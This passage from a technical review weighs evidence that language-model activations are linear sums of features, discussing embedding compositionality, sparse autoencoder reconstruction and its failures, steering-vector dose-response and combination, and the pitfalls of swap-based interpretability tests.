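A stricter test is to predict the vector for a combination of features that was left out of the fit. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran this test on 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues with digital assistants. Each sentence has three or four labels from a list of 47. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre.

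They averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of labels, which gave 90 average vectors. They then set one average aside, found the 47 label vectors whose sums best fitted the other 89, and added up the vectors for the missing combination's labels to predict its average. They repeated this for every combination, and again after shuffling the labels. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors, and how often the real vector was among the five nearest to the prediction.

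| Embedding | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled | In top five, true labels | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The label vectors clearly carry over to new combinations. But the cosine similarity means little without the shuffled baseline. Llama's sentence vectors all point in similar directions, so even shuffled labels reach 0.82, which makes its seemingly best score of 0.94 less impressive. In an untrained BERT, an older type of language model, real and shuffled labels both scored 0.99.

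Guo and colleagues conclude that additive composition emerges during training, but their retrieval scores give some reason to doubt this. The right combination ranked in the top five in 44% of cases for untrained BERT and 48% for the fully trained model. Random weights still preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, which may explain the untrained model's score.

They also report that additivity drops in the last layer of SBERT, where the cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78. With shuffled labels it falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the true labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Retrieval hardly changes, from 62% to 59%. The last layer seems to spread the vectors apart without damaging the sums much.

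Additivity was weaker for word2vec, an older kind of word embedding. When Guo and colleagues added vectors for a root and its suffixes, as in "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily", the sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the word's real vector. This was higher than with shuffled parts, but it left most of the vector unexplained.

### Is addition the right function?

To compare addition with its alternatives, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, used 8,956 compound words such as "bookstore". They predicted each compound's embedding from the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of its two parts, using six functions. These are the average cosine similarities with the real embedding, across models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI:

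| Function | Form | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $u + v$ | 0.77 |
| Weighted addition | $au + bv$ | 0.77 |
| Entry-by-entry product | $u \circ v$ | −0.03 |
| Dilation | stretches one vector along the other | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | $Au + Bv + c$ | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | nonlinear | 0.80 |

Ridge regression did best, and it still adds the two word vectors, after multiplying each by a matrix fitted for its position. It can therefore give "bookcase" and "casebook" different vectors, which plain addition cannot do. The gap between 0.77 and 0.87 shows a departure from plain addition, but not from linearity.

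The neural network's lower score leaves open whether a nonlinear function can help, because the network's last hidden layer had only 128 neurons. This confined its predictions to 128 dimensions, whereas the embeddings had 768 to 3,072.

Nagar and colleagues compared the scores with the similarity between random pairs of compounds. In the three newer models, the predictions were far closer to their targets than random compounds were to each other. BERT scored 0.89 with plain addition, but its random pairs were often about as similar. This baseline is still lenient, since a compound's embedding may also be close to that of either part alone. A harder test would be whether the sum is closer to the compound's embedding than either part's embedding is.

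Invented compounds such as "zoodough" gave almost the same results as real ones. In the Mistral model, addition reached 0.862 on 10,000 invented compounds and 0.854 on real ones. Nagar and colleagues take this as evidence that composition comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. A simpler explanation is that an invented word has no established meaning, so the model must rely mostly on the word's parts. Attributing the result to architecture would require repeating the experiment on untrained models.

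Images give similar results. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) computed a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors approximated the third. Over ten such examples, the sum was significantly closer to the combined picture's vector than the two separate vectors were to each other. Adding the pixels gave no such advantage, so the additive structure comes from the network rather than the pictures.

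Cosine similarity ignores length, so the sum and the average of a set of vectors have the same cosine similarity to any other vector. Tests that rely on it can check additivity only up to an overall scale. They do not test whether a feature that is twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long.

### Rebuilding activations from a learned dictionary

Labelled attributes test only the features that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It rebuilds an activation $h$ as

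$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j(h)\, d_j,$$

where the directions $d_j$ form its dictionary and the values $z_j$ are mostly zero. Its encoder computes these values by applying a linear map to $h$, followed by a ReLU or a similar function. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ while keeping few values active, either through a penalty or by retaining only the $k$ largest (the top-k design). Dictionaries often have 16 to 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

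Researchers usually report the explained variance, which is the $R^2$ of the whole vector. Even at a score of 0.85, the typical length of the error is $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the activation's typical distance from its average.

The score is informative only because the dictionary is sparse, since without sparsity the formula fits any vector. If a sparse dictionary scored 1, each activation would be a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, as the hypothesis requires. We might then be able to identify the list using the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, but the theorem assumes an exact fit, and real scores are well below 1.

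A second measure, the loss after substitution, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat h$ replaces the original activation. Errors count by their effect on the prediction, so a small error can matter more than a large one. But the measure evaluates only the sum, so any reconstruction close enough to the original will score well, whichever directions produced it.

Poor results are also easy to misread. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors "pathological". Later, Heimersheim and others compared the reconstructions with changes that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. Random changes had been too easy a comparison, because models are less sensitive to random directions than to the directions along which real activations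 differ.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

The best way to test whether reconstruction identifies features is to use data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors, each a sum of on average 20 of 3,200 feature directions, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of directions and the correct average number active.

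When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, the top-k autoencoder, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k type then found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common.

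A high score therefore doesn't show that the directions are right. These autoencoders missed nearly 30% of the variance even in data that fitted the hypothesis perfectly, so a low score doesn't refute it either.

This was a hard case because the data had only 100 dimensions. The formula $k \log(d/k)$ for sparse optimisation gives a required width of about 101, before constant factors, for 20 active features out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks would be harder still because their features are correlated. That may be true, but real layers are also much wider.

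### What dictionaries fail to explain

On real activations, the error has structure and can be partly predicted from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using published dictionaries of many sizes. A linear map from the activation $h$ to the error vector $h - \hat h$ explained between 15 and 72% of the error's variance on new data, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length even better, usually with an $R^2$ between 0.7 and 0.95.

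A missing feature can produce an error of this kind. If the dictionary has no direction for "the text is in French", for example, its reconstructions of activations on French texts lack that feature's vector $w$. If a linear readout $v$ recovers the feature's value from the activation $h$, then the linear map $h \mapsto (v \cdot h)\,w$ predicts the missing piece. As expected, this part of the error shrank with larger dictionaries, which have room for more features.

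The part that the linear map could not predict, by contrast, stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active directions stayed the same. To use invented numbers, a dictionary might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, of which the linear map predicts 10 points and misses 10. A larger dictionary might leave 16%, of which the map predicts 6 points and still misses 10. If this pattern continues, enlarging a dictionary of this kind will never be enough to explain all of the variance. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

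Engels and colleagues call the persistent part of the error "nonlinear error". They trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error and others on the linear error. Those trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their input less accurately and learned directions that were harder to interpret. When the original autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the nonlinear error raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

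This error is called nonlinear only because it is not a linear function of the activation. An encoder that applies a threshold produces it even when the features add up perfectly. Features in nonlinear superposition that the dictionary misses would also add to it, because no linear readout recovers them well. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the encoder's mistakes by searching for better feature values for each input, but the nonlinear error fell only slightly. It fell further when they used the output of dictionaries from earlier layers. Much of it remains unexplained, and might consist of dense variation that no short list of directions can describe, curved features that would each need many directions, or interactions between features.

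### Directions that barely leave their random start

A reconstruction score can also look good when the dictionary has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 dimensions. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each direction. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

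These restricted autoencoders scored surprisingly well. The looser version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained autoencoder. When short descriptions written by a language model were used to predict when a direction is active, the looser version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. When the researchers used single directions to detect concepts such as the sentiment of a review, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, the looser version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

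But a direction can still change considerably while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start. The vector $0.8s + 0.6t$ satisfies the limit when $s$ is the random start and $t$ is any perpendicular direction, and its similarity with $t$ is 0.6. The looser version could therefore place a direction fairly close to almost any target. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. The encoder could still learn which inputs should activate each direction, which the description test depends on. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the directions had a description score above 0.7.

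The concept-detection result is harder to dismiss. At one sparsity level, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, which seems right.

### Features that keep coming back

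Earlier studies found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts learned partly different directions, and that broad features in small dictionaries often split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. These findings gave reason to doubt that dictionaries find real features, because separately trained dictionaries should find the same ones if they do. Peng and colleagues argue that both findings are compatible with a fixed list of "atomic" features, from which the model builds all its activations.

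Their main theorem describes a dictionary that is too small for the full list. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. Under certain conditions on the data, a nearly optimal dictionary with $m$ directions recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep them and add rarer ones. The guarantee itself is weak. If the probabilities fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, it covers only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features, which is 64 for 4,096 directions before constant factors. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

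Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two large embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, a value that unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions practically never reach. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

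Between 26 and 59% of the directions also had a match in a dictionary trained on different texts, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, of principal components. The recurring directions therefore do not simply reflect the overall variation in each set of texts.

To explain splitting, Peng and colleagues consider a model with atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", where "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with room for one direction learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no direction responds to all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

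Words beginning with "a" showed this pattern. In the smallest dictionary, one direction responded to 96% of the "ab" words and nearly all the other "a" words tested. With 2,048 directions, the corresponding direction responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate "ab" direction was active instead. With 131,072 directions, the figure was back to 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more directions per text, so much of the splitting may come from too strict a limit on active directions.

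This much agreement is hard to reconcile with directions that barely leave their random starts. Suppose two directions, from dictionaries with independent starts, moved towards the same target while each kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start. Their similarity to each other would typically be only about 0.36, well below the threshold for a match. The studies also differ in method. Peng and colleagues used top-k autoencoders, the type that recovered the most features from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Both studies found that dictionaries recover common features first.

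The evidence for atomic features is still limited. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models and suggest testing the residual stream of a language model next. Nearly a third of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries did not recur in all the larger ones. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had closely correlated activity across the largest dictionaries of the two models. Recurrence also shows only that the activations contain a stable structure, not that a model uses it.

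### Do interaction terms earn their place?

If sums leave a structured remainder, one remedy is to add products of features. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a top-k autoencoder with 50,000 directions on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict its error from the feature values. That network has a linear part and a part built from

$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, (v_i \circ v_j),$$

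where $v_i$ is a list of 300 learned numbers for feature $i$ and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A term in this sum is nonzero only when both of its features are active. There are 1.25 billion pairs, but no computer has to go through them one by one. For two numbers, $ab = \frac{1}{2}\left[(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2\right]$, and the same trick gives the whole sum from one total and its squares.

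The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%, so the products removed only about 1% of the original error. The linear part still fits the additive description, because adding two weighted sums gives another weighted sum. Its large contribution suggests that a better linear fit was possible than the one the original dictionary gave.

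Claflin then trained all the parts together, which reduced the error by 41% compared with the plain autoencoder. The next test replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The linear part alone reduced this divergence by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Claflin emphasises how much the products achieve with about 3% of the parameters, but they add only one percentage point to the linear part's reduction. Claflin acknowledges this overlap and suggests that most feature computation may be of low order.

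The model with the 41% gain is also larger. The added parts account for about a third of its 496 million parameters, so a fairer comparison would use the same number of parameters for additional ordinary directions.

Claflin found one learned interaction that affected the output. Changing its strength altered the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). However, Claflin had selected it from 7,500 candidates because it responded strongly to both attributes. Such interactions were also hard to interpret from the texts that activated them most strongly, since the top tokens were often "that" or a closing bracket.

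The small benefit from products is compatible with the much larger interaction between words and their classes, because a dictionary with 50,000 directions can give common combinations, such as "walk as a verb", their own directions. The interaction between the two labelled attributes then becomes one more term in the sum. A dictionary can't do this for all 1.25 billion pairs, so products are most likely to help with rare combinations, which have little effect on an average error.

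## Does adding a vector change behaviour as the linear view predicts?

Adding a vector to a model's activations, a technique called steering, often changes the output in the intended way, but the size of the change seldom grows in proportion to the vector's length. Researchers usually build the vector by taking the average activation on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. If the linear view is right, doubling the vector's length should double its effect, and adding two vectors together should produce the sum of their separate effects.

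Let $F(h)$ be a number computed from the model's output when a layer's activation is $h$, such as the logit of "happy" minus the logit of "sad". The output interaction of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$F(h+a+b) - F(h+a) - F(h+b) + F(h).$$

It is zero if the effects add. Setting $b = a$ gives $F(h+2a) - 2F(h+a) + F(h)$, which is zero if doubling the vector doubles its effect, so the same quantity tests both predictions. (It measures how the output responds, unlike the interaction of Houghton and colleagues, which measures how a word and its class combine within the activation.)

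Very short vectors pass this test in almost any network. If $F$ is smooth, halving both vectors roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. The linear view is therefore useful only if it also holds for vectors long enough to change what the model writes.

### Logits, probabilities and chosen answers

Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" and gives each a probability of 0.5, so the difference between their logits is 0. Two vectors each raise this difference by 2, and together they raise it by 4, so the interaction in logits is zero. The probability of "yes" is 0.50 with neither vector, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, so the interaction in probability is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The vectors appear to weaken each other's effects only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

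If the difference starts at −4 instead, each of the same two vectors alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, and both together raise it to 0.50. The interaction is now +0.28, so the vectors seem to reinforce each other. If it starts at −3 and we record only the model's preferred answer, each vector alone leaves the answer at "no", but both together change it to "yes".

A claim that two vectors interact means little unless it specifies the output scale. Logits are usually better for studying how a model works, and probabilities or chosen answers for studying what a user will see. Most steering experiments report the share of generated texts that show some property, which can make a linear response look very nonlinear.

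### Dose and response

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what probabilities should do when logits respond perfectly linearly. In their simplified model, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logit of each token $z$ at a fixed rate $m_z$. The token's probability $p_z$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z \left(m_z - \sum_y p_y m_y\right).$$

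A token becomes more likely only while its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average. As the strength $\alpha$ grows, probability moves to the fastest-rising tokens, so the average increases and overtakes most of the others. Here is an invented example with three tokens, whose logits start at 4, 2 and −2:

| Strength | "the" (rate 0) | "happy" (rate 1) | "joyful" (rate 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
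| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls back to its starting value, although every logit changes linearly. The combined probability of the two happy words only increases, along an S-shaped curve.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these shapes in eleven language models, using concepts such as joy, optimism and mathematics. Most of the tokens they tracked did rise and fall in probability. To measure the whole concept, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of these curves were S-shaped, and the exceptions occurred where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. An S-shaped curve is therefore not evidence against a linear response in the logits.

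At high strengths, however, normalisation makes the logits themselves level off. For example, if we add $\alpha$ to the first entry of the activation (0, 1) and divide the result by its length, the first entry becomes 0.71 at strength 1, 0.89 at strength 2 and 0.95 at strength 3, and it can never exceed 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a transformer's logits approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector, so the prompt's effect on them fades as strength increases.

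Steering also raises the model's loss on ordinary text. A small push in either direction can't improve a perfectly trained model, so the theory predicts that, near zero strength, the loss rises with the square of the strength. Doubling a small vector would then make the increase in loss about four times as large. The measured loss was U-shaped around zero in all the models and levelled off at high strengths.

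A long vector can also have effects that don't appear at all with a short one. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that responses increase steadily with steering strength until the text collapses. It suggests starting at a strength of about 0.005. At 0.03 and above, Qwen2.5 models began to produce Chinese words related to the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when the vector represented hostility.

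Averages can hide failures on individual inputs. A common measure of steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit differences at several steering strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supplements this slope with the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way. If a vector adds 3 to the logit difference on 70% of inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average gain is 1.8, even though steering moves 30% of inputs the wrong way. If $F$ were linear, the vector would produce the same change on every input, so even one reversal is a departure from linearity.

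As a model writes a whole answer, its earlier words also affect what it writes next. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B was steered off topic, interrupted itself with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. This recovery differs from the self-repair discussed earlier, which happens between layers while the model computes a single token.

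### Which directions steer well?

The linear view does better at predicting which directions will work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging from a probe's readout vector to the difference between the two average activations. Under the linear view, an added vector should affect behaviour only through its component along that difference. If each vector is added at the greatest strength that a fixed limit on side effects allows, its effect should be proportional to that strength times its cosine similarity with the difference.

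Across 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 in each of six combinations of model and concept. The probe's own direction steered weakly. Its cosine similarity with the difference of averages was only 0.25 to 0.46, and within the budget it could be added at only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength, so the formula predicts at most about 70% of the effect of the difference of averages. These are good results for such a simple formula, although its predictions were too low in two places and correlation measures the shape of the curve more than its height.

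A feature that a probe can detect may also have no effect when added. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) approximates the model's response by passing the steering vector directly through the final normalisation and the output directions, as in the logit lens. For 24 pairs of opposed concepts, a score for how linearly accessible each concept was in this output space predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering along them had no effect.

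### Two vectors at once

Two steering vectors can weaken each other without any interaction. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" tones of writing, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". Suppose each tone depends only on how far the activation moves along its own vector, and all the vectors have length 1. Adding "concise" and "expert" together moves the activation 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each, little more than half as far as either vector would alone. Adding "casual" and "empathetic" together moves it 1.46 along each.

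The "concise" vector added by itself already makes the text less expert by 0.45, so the output interaction is zero in both cases, and the linear view predicts the cancellation. Detecting a real departure from additivity requires measuring both tones under each vector alone, but many studies report only whether the combination worked.

Adding several vectors at once has given mixed results. Earlier researchers found that adding them at the same layer can be destructive, and had more success with separate layers, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026). Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues tested combinations more systematically in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), using four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One combination changed the language of the answer and made it shorter.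 They looked for the best layer and strength for each vector separately, then used both vectors in the same run.

Two vectors combined in this way generally produced both effects. Kang and colleagues found that combinations became less reliable as the vectors' cosine similarity rose, as it did for the language and conciseness vectors in later layers. In one of their successful examples, the model answered an English question about vaccination in a few words of German, with two grammatical errors.

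This is useful evidence that two effects can coexist, but it is a weak test of additivity. An answer counted as German only if a classifier gave German a probability above 95%, so the measure misses most changes in strength. And when the vectors are added at different layers, the earlier one has already changed the activation to which the later one is added, so the experiment does not measure the interaction defined by the formula above.

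Nearly perpendicular vectors are also not always available. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering directions for the "Big Five" personality traits were geometrically dependent. By contrast, *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from changes to a model's weights, reports that its vectors combine accurately by plain addition.

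### Flat regions and sharp borders

If a model responded linearly, moving an activation gradually from one prompt's value to another's would change the output at a constant rate. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), using pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer, replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, and measured how far the model's final activation moved as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1.

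The model's response hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then almost stopped changing. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar course, so the jump also appeared in the model's predictions. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the response of a small Qwen2 model was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activation space contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect.

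Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. The models therefore learn the nonlinearity. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions can produce interactions of either sign. Suppose the output switches from 0 to 1 when a push exceeds 1. Two pushes of 0.6 have no effect separately but together switch the output, so the interaction is +1. Two pushes of 1.2 each switch the output alone, but together they still change it by only 1, so the interaction is −1.

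The border also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that it lies slightly further away towards a mixture of two candidate feature directions than towards either one alone. They also steered Gemma-2-9B towards poverty and towards femininity, using the prompt "The other day I met someone who". The model continued with a poor man when steered towards poverty, a woman's earrings when steered towards femininity, and a homeless woman when steered towards both. Both themes can therefore appear even though the size of the response is not additive. They acknowledge that flat regions may not be a sign of error correction. Later layers might instead be moving unusual activations back towards the kind that real text produces.

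In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of such a pull. They rotated activations while keeping their length constant and measured how fast a later layer's output changed. The output changed slowly near each real activation and quickly between them. They then generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Most pairs of artificial activations shared a single slow region, whereas a fast region separated most pairs of real ones. English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own slow region, which Finlayson and colleagues call a basin.

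This suggests choosing a steering strength for each activation instead of adding the same vector to all of them. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the vector's length so that each activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that were Chinese, and the percentage that clearly belonged to another script, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages.

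| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Slowest point of the basin | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Aiming for the basin helped, particularly on web text, which differs in style from the Wikipedia text used for tuning. But it beat a well-chosen fixed strength by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and knowing the best strength for each token would have added another 4 to 10. Basins therefore explain part of why the same vector works on one token and not on another. The plain vector already changed most tokens, which is why steering is popular even though the response is curved.

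Under the linear view, removing a feature and doubling it should have equal and opposite effects, because they move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts Jack Lindsey's finding that removing a sparse autoencoder's feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did. Weakening the feature had almost as strong an effect as removing it.

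### Swapping part of an activation

A steering vector may push an activation somewhere that no text would. Swap tests try to stay closer to normal operation by copying values from a real run. Let $h_b$ be the activation on one input, $h_s$ the activation on another, and $P$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

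which copies only the part of $h_s$ that lies along those directions. If they carry the sentiment of a film review, a swap between a positive and a negative review should reverse the model's verdict and leave everything else alone.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the directions. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, with named intermediate variables. Training then adjusts $P$ so that swapping the subspace has the same effect on the network's output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's. The usual score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

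Swapping only the part of an activation learned by distributed alignment search often affects the output more than swapping the whole activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, the method's typical score is two to three times that of a whole swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this larger effect does not necessarily mean the method has isolated the feature cleanly.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If the response is linear, swapping along a single direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole swap. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

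$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert + w \cdot \Delta\right),$$

which is never less than $w \cdot \Delta$. The direction that achieves it lies midway between $w$ and $\Delta$. A method that rewards large effects will tend to find such directions, even in a perfectly linear network.

On film reviews in a small Qwen model, intervening on the learned direction at the last layer had three times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the whole swap's effect instead of rewarding larger effects, and this held across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned subspace therefore comes partly from how the subspace was trained.

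### Dormant pathways

The formula still gives a positive number when $w \cdot \Delta = 0$ and the whole swap does nothing. Makelov and colleagues had described this case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion.

Swapping only part of an activation between prompts can give a misleading result. In a simple example, the activation has two entries, $(x, y)$. Later layers ignore $x$, which is 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The output depends on $y$, but $y$ is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from the second prompt to the first gives (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. If we instead swap only the part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the output changes. The difference between the prompts is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new activation is (1, 1). Now $y$ is active,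 which opens a pathway that neither prompt uses. The change in output can look like evidence that the model uses the information in $x$. Makelov and colleagues call $x$ disconnected and $y$ dormant, and prove that this illusion is strongest when the direction combines the two equally, as it does here.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because reasonable explanations can also meet it, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

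The reply makes a fair point about the definition. Any direction can be split into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that they don't, so a disconnected part is not suspicious by itself. An effect larger than that of swapping the whole activation doesn't prove an illusion either, since a model may contain two signals that oppose each other. But the arithmetic of the example is correct, and a high swap score cannot rule out an illusion of that kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found sites inside models where the learned direction had an effect but swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

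### Does one direction choose between "a" and "an"?

One way to avoid this problem is to find the direction without training it to change the output. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) did this for the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. They used a linear probe instead of distributed alignment search. They trained it on the embeddings of words like "banana" and "apple", where spelling and sound agree, then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the probe classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly. After they removed the probe's direction from all the embeddings, neither a new linear probe nor a nonlinear one did better than chance in cross-validation.

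To test whether the models use the direction, Kim and Lee sampled 500 artificial word embeddings and varied only their component along this direction. Each embedding stood for an unknown noun in a Chinese sentence that the models had to translate into English. As the component moved from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, the models' preference changed from "a" to "an". Kim and Lee plotted a difference between two probabilities, so the bend in the curve is weak evidence about whether the logits respond linearly.

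However, a model writes the article before the noun. Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the activation just before the article to the one from which the model predicts the noun, and used it to find the corresponding direction in the earlier activation. In late layers, replacing the activation's component along this single direction with the average for the other article changed the model's choice in up to 84 to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

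That is strong evidence that a single direction has a causal role, and the probe's training did not favour finding a dormant pathway. It doesn't show that the direction carries all the information in the late layers, because Kim and Lee tested removing it only in the embeddings. The direction's function also seems narrow. When they asked the models directly whether an artificial noun began with a vowel sound, changing the noun's component along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect.

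### Matching any network to any algorithm

All these swaps use linear maps, which could miss a feature that lies along a curve or has a more complicated shape. Nonlinear maps could capture such features, but the map has to be restricted in some way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that swap tests are uninformative without such limits, because almost any network can then be matched to almost any algorithm.

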